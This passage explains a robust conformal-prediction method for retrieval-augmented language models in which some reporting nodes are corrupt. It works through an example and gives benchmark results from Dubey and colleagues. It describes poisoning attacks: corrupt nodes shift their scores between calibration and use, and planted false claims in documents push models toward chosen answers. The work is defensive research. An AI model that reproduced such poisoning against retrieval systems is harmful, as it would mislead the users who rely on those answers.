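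The method assumes that at most A of the K nodes reporting to the hub are corrupt, but not which ones. Corrupt nodes may report any scores, both during calibration and for new questions. Any group of at least K − A nodes could be the honest ones, so the method calculates a threshold for each such group from its calibration scores. It keeps an answer if the average score from at least one group passes that group's threshold. With 16 nodes and up to two corrupt ones, there are 137 groups to check.

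Using the same group of nodes for both steps keeps the sets small. In an example from the paper, the question is which material conducts electricity. Fourteen nodes give wood a nonconformity score of 0.10 after scoring 0 on every calibration question, while the other two report 0.80 in calibration and 0.90 for wood. A rule that allowed different groups could take a threshold of 0.114 from a group that includes the two high-scoring nodes and compare it with the 0.10 average of the 14 low-scoring nodes, so wood would stay in the set. Requiring the same group excludes wood, because every node's score for wood is 0.10 higher than its calibration score.

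If the true honest group is among those considered, the final set contains every answer that this group alone would have kept. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α whatever the corrupt nodes report. The corrupt nodes also can't concentrate failures on questions they choose, as they could under the 1 − α − e bound. If nodes become corrupt at random, the guaranteed coverage falls by the probability that more than A nodes are corrupt.

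Dubey and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with 16 nodes, two of them corrupt. The coverage columns below show an attack that reports low scores in calibration and high ones afterwards. The set sizes come from a different attack, in which the corrupt nodes always report the highest score:

| Model and benchmark | Average set size (of 4) | Coverage | Coverage when simply averaging all nodes |
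|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, OpenBookQA | 1.18 | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MedQA-US | 2.31 | 89.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MedMCQA | 2.77 | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OpenBookQA | 1.87 | 90.4% | 82.1% |

They also planted false claims in the nodes' documents. An affected node chose the planted answer on 75% to 94% of OpenBookQA questions. Coverage held when the claims were also present during calibration. When the source was truthful during calibration and false afterwards, simple averaging covered 78% to 86% of questions, while the new method covered 90% to 91%.

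The guarantee doesn't cover tampered calibration labels or planted documents that reach more than A nodes after calibration. A single public collection has no separate owners to serve as nodes. A team could divide it by source, but an attacker who publishes on many sites could corrupt many of the parts.

For a single collection, counting votes across passages could provide a similar guarantee. Suppose the generator gives one answer for each of the top ten passages, and calibration on clean data shows that keeping answers with at least t votes gives 90% coverage. Planting m passages can remove at most m votes from the correct answer, so lowering the threshold to t − m preserves the 90% coverage. A false answer supported only by planted passages gets at most m votes, so it is excluded if t is greater than 2m. With t = 4 and m = 1, the system would keep answers with at least three votes. This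 argument also follows from the definitions and has not been tested experimentally. It would help little with a fact found in only one passage, because t would then be 1 and a single planted passage would lower the threshold to zero.
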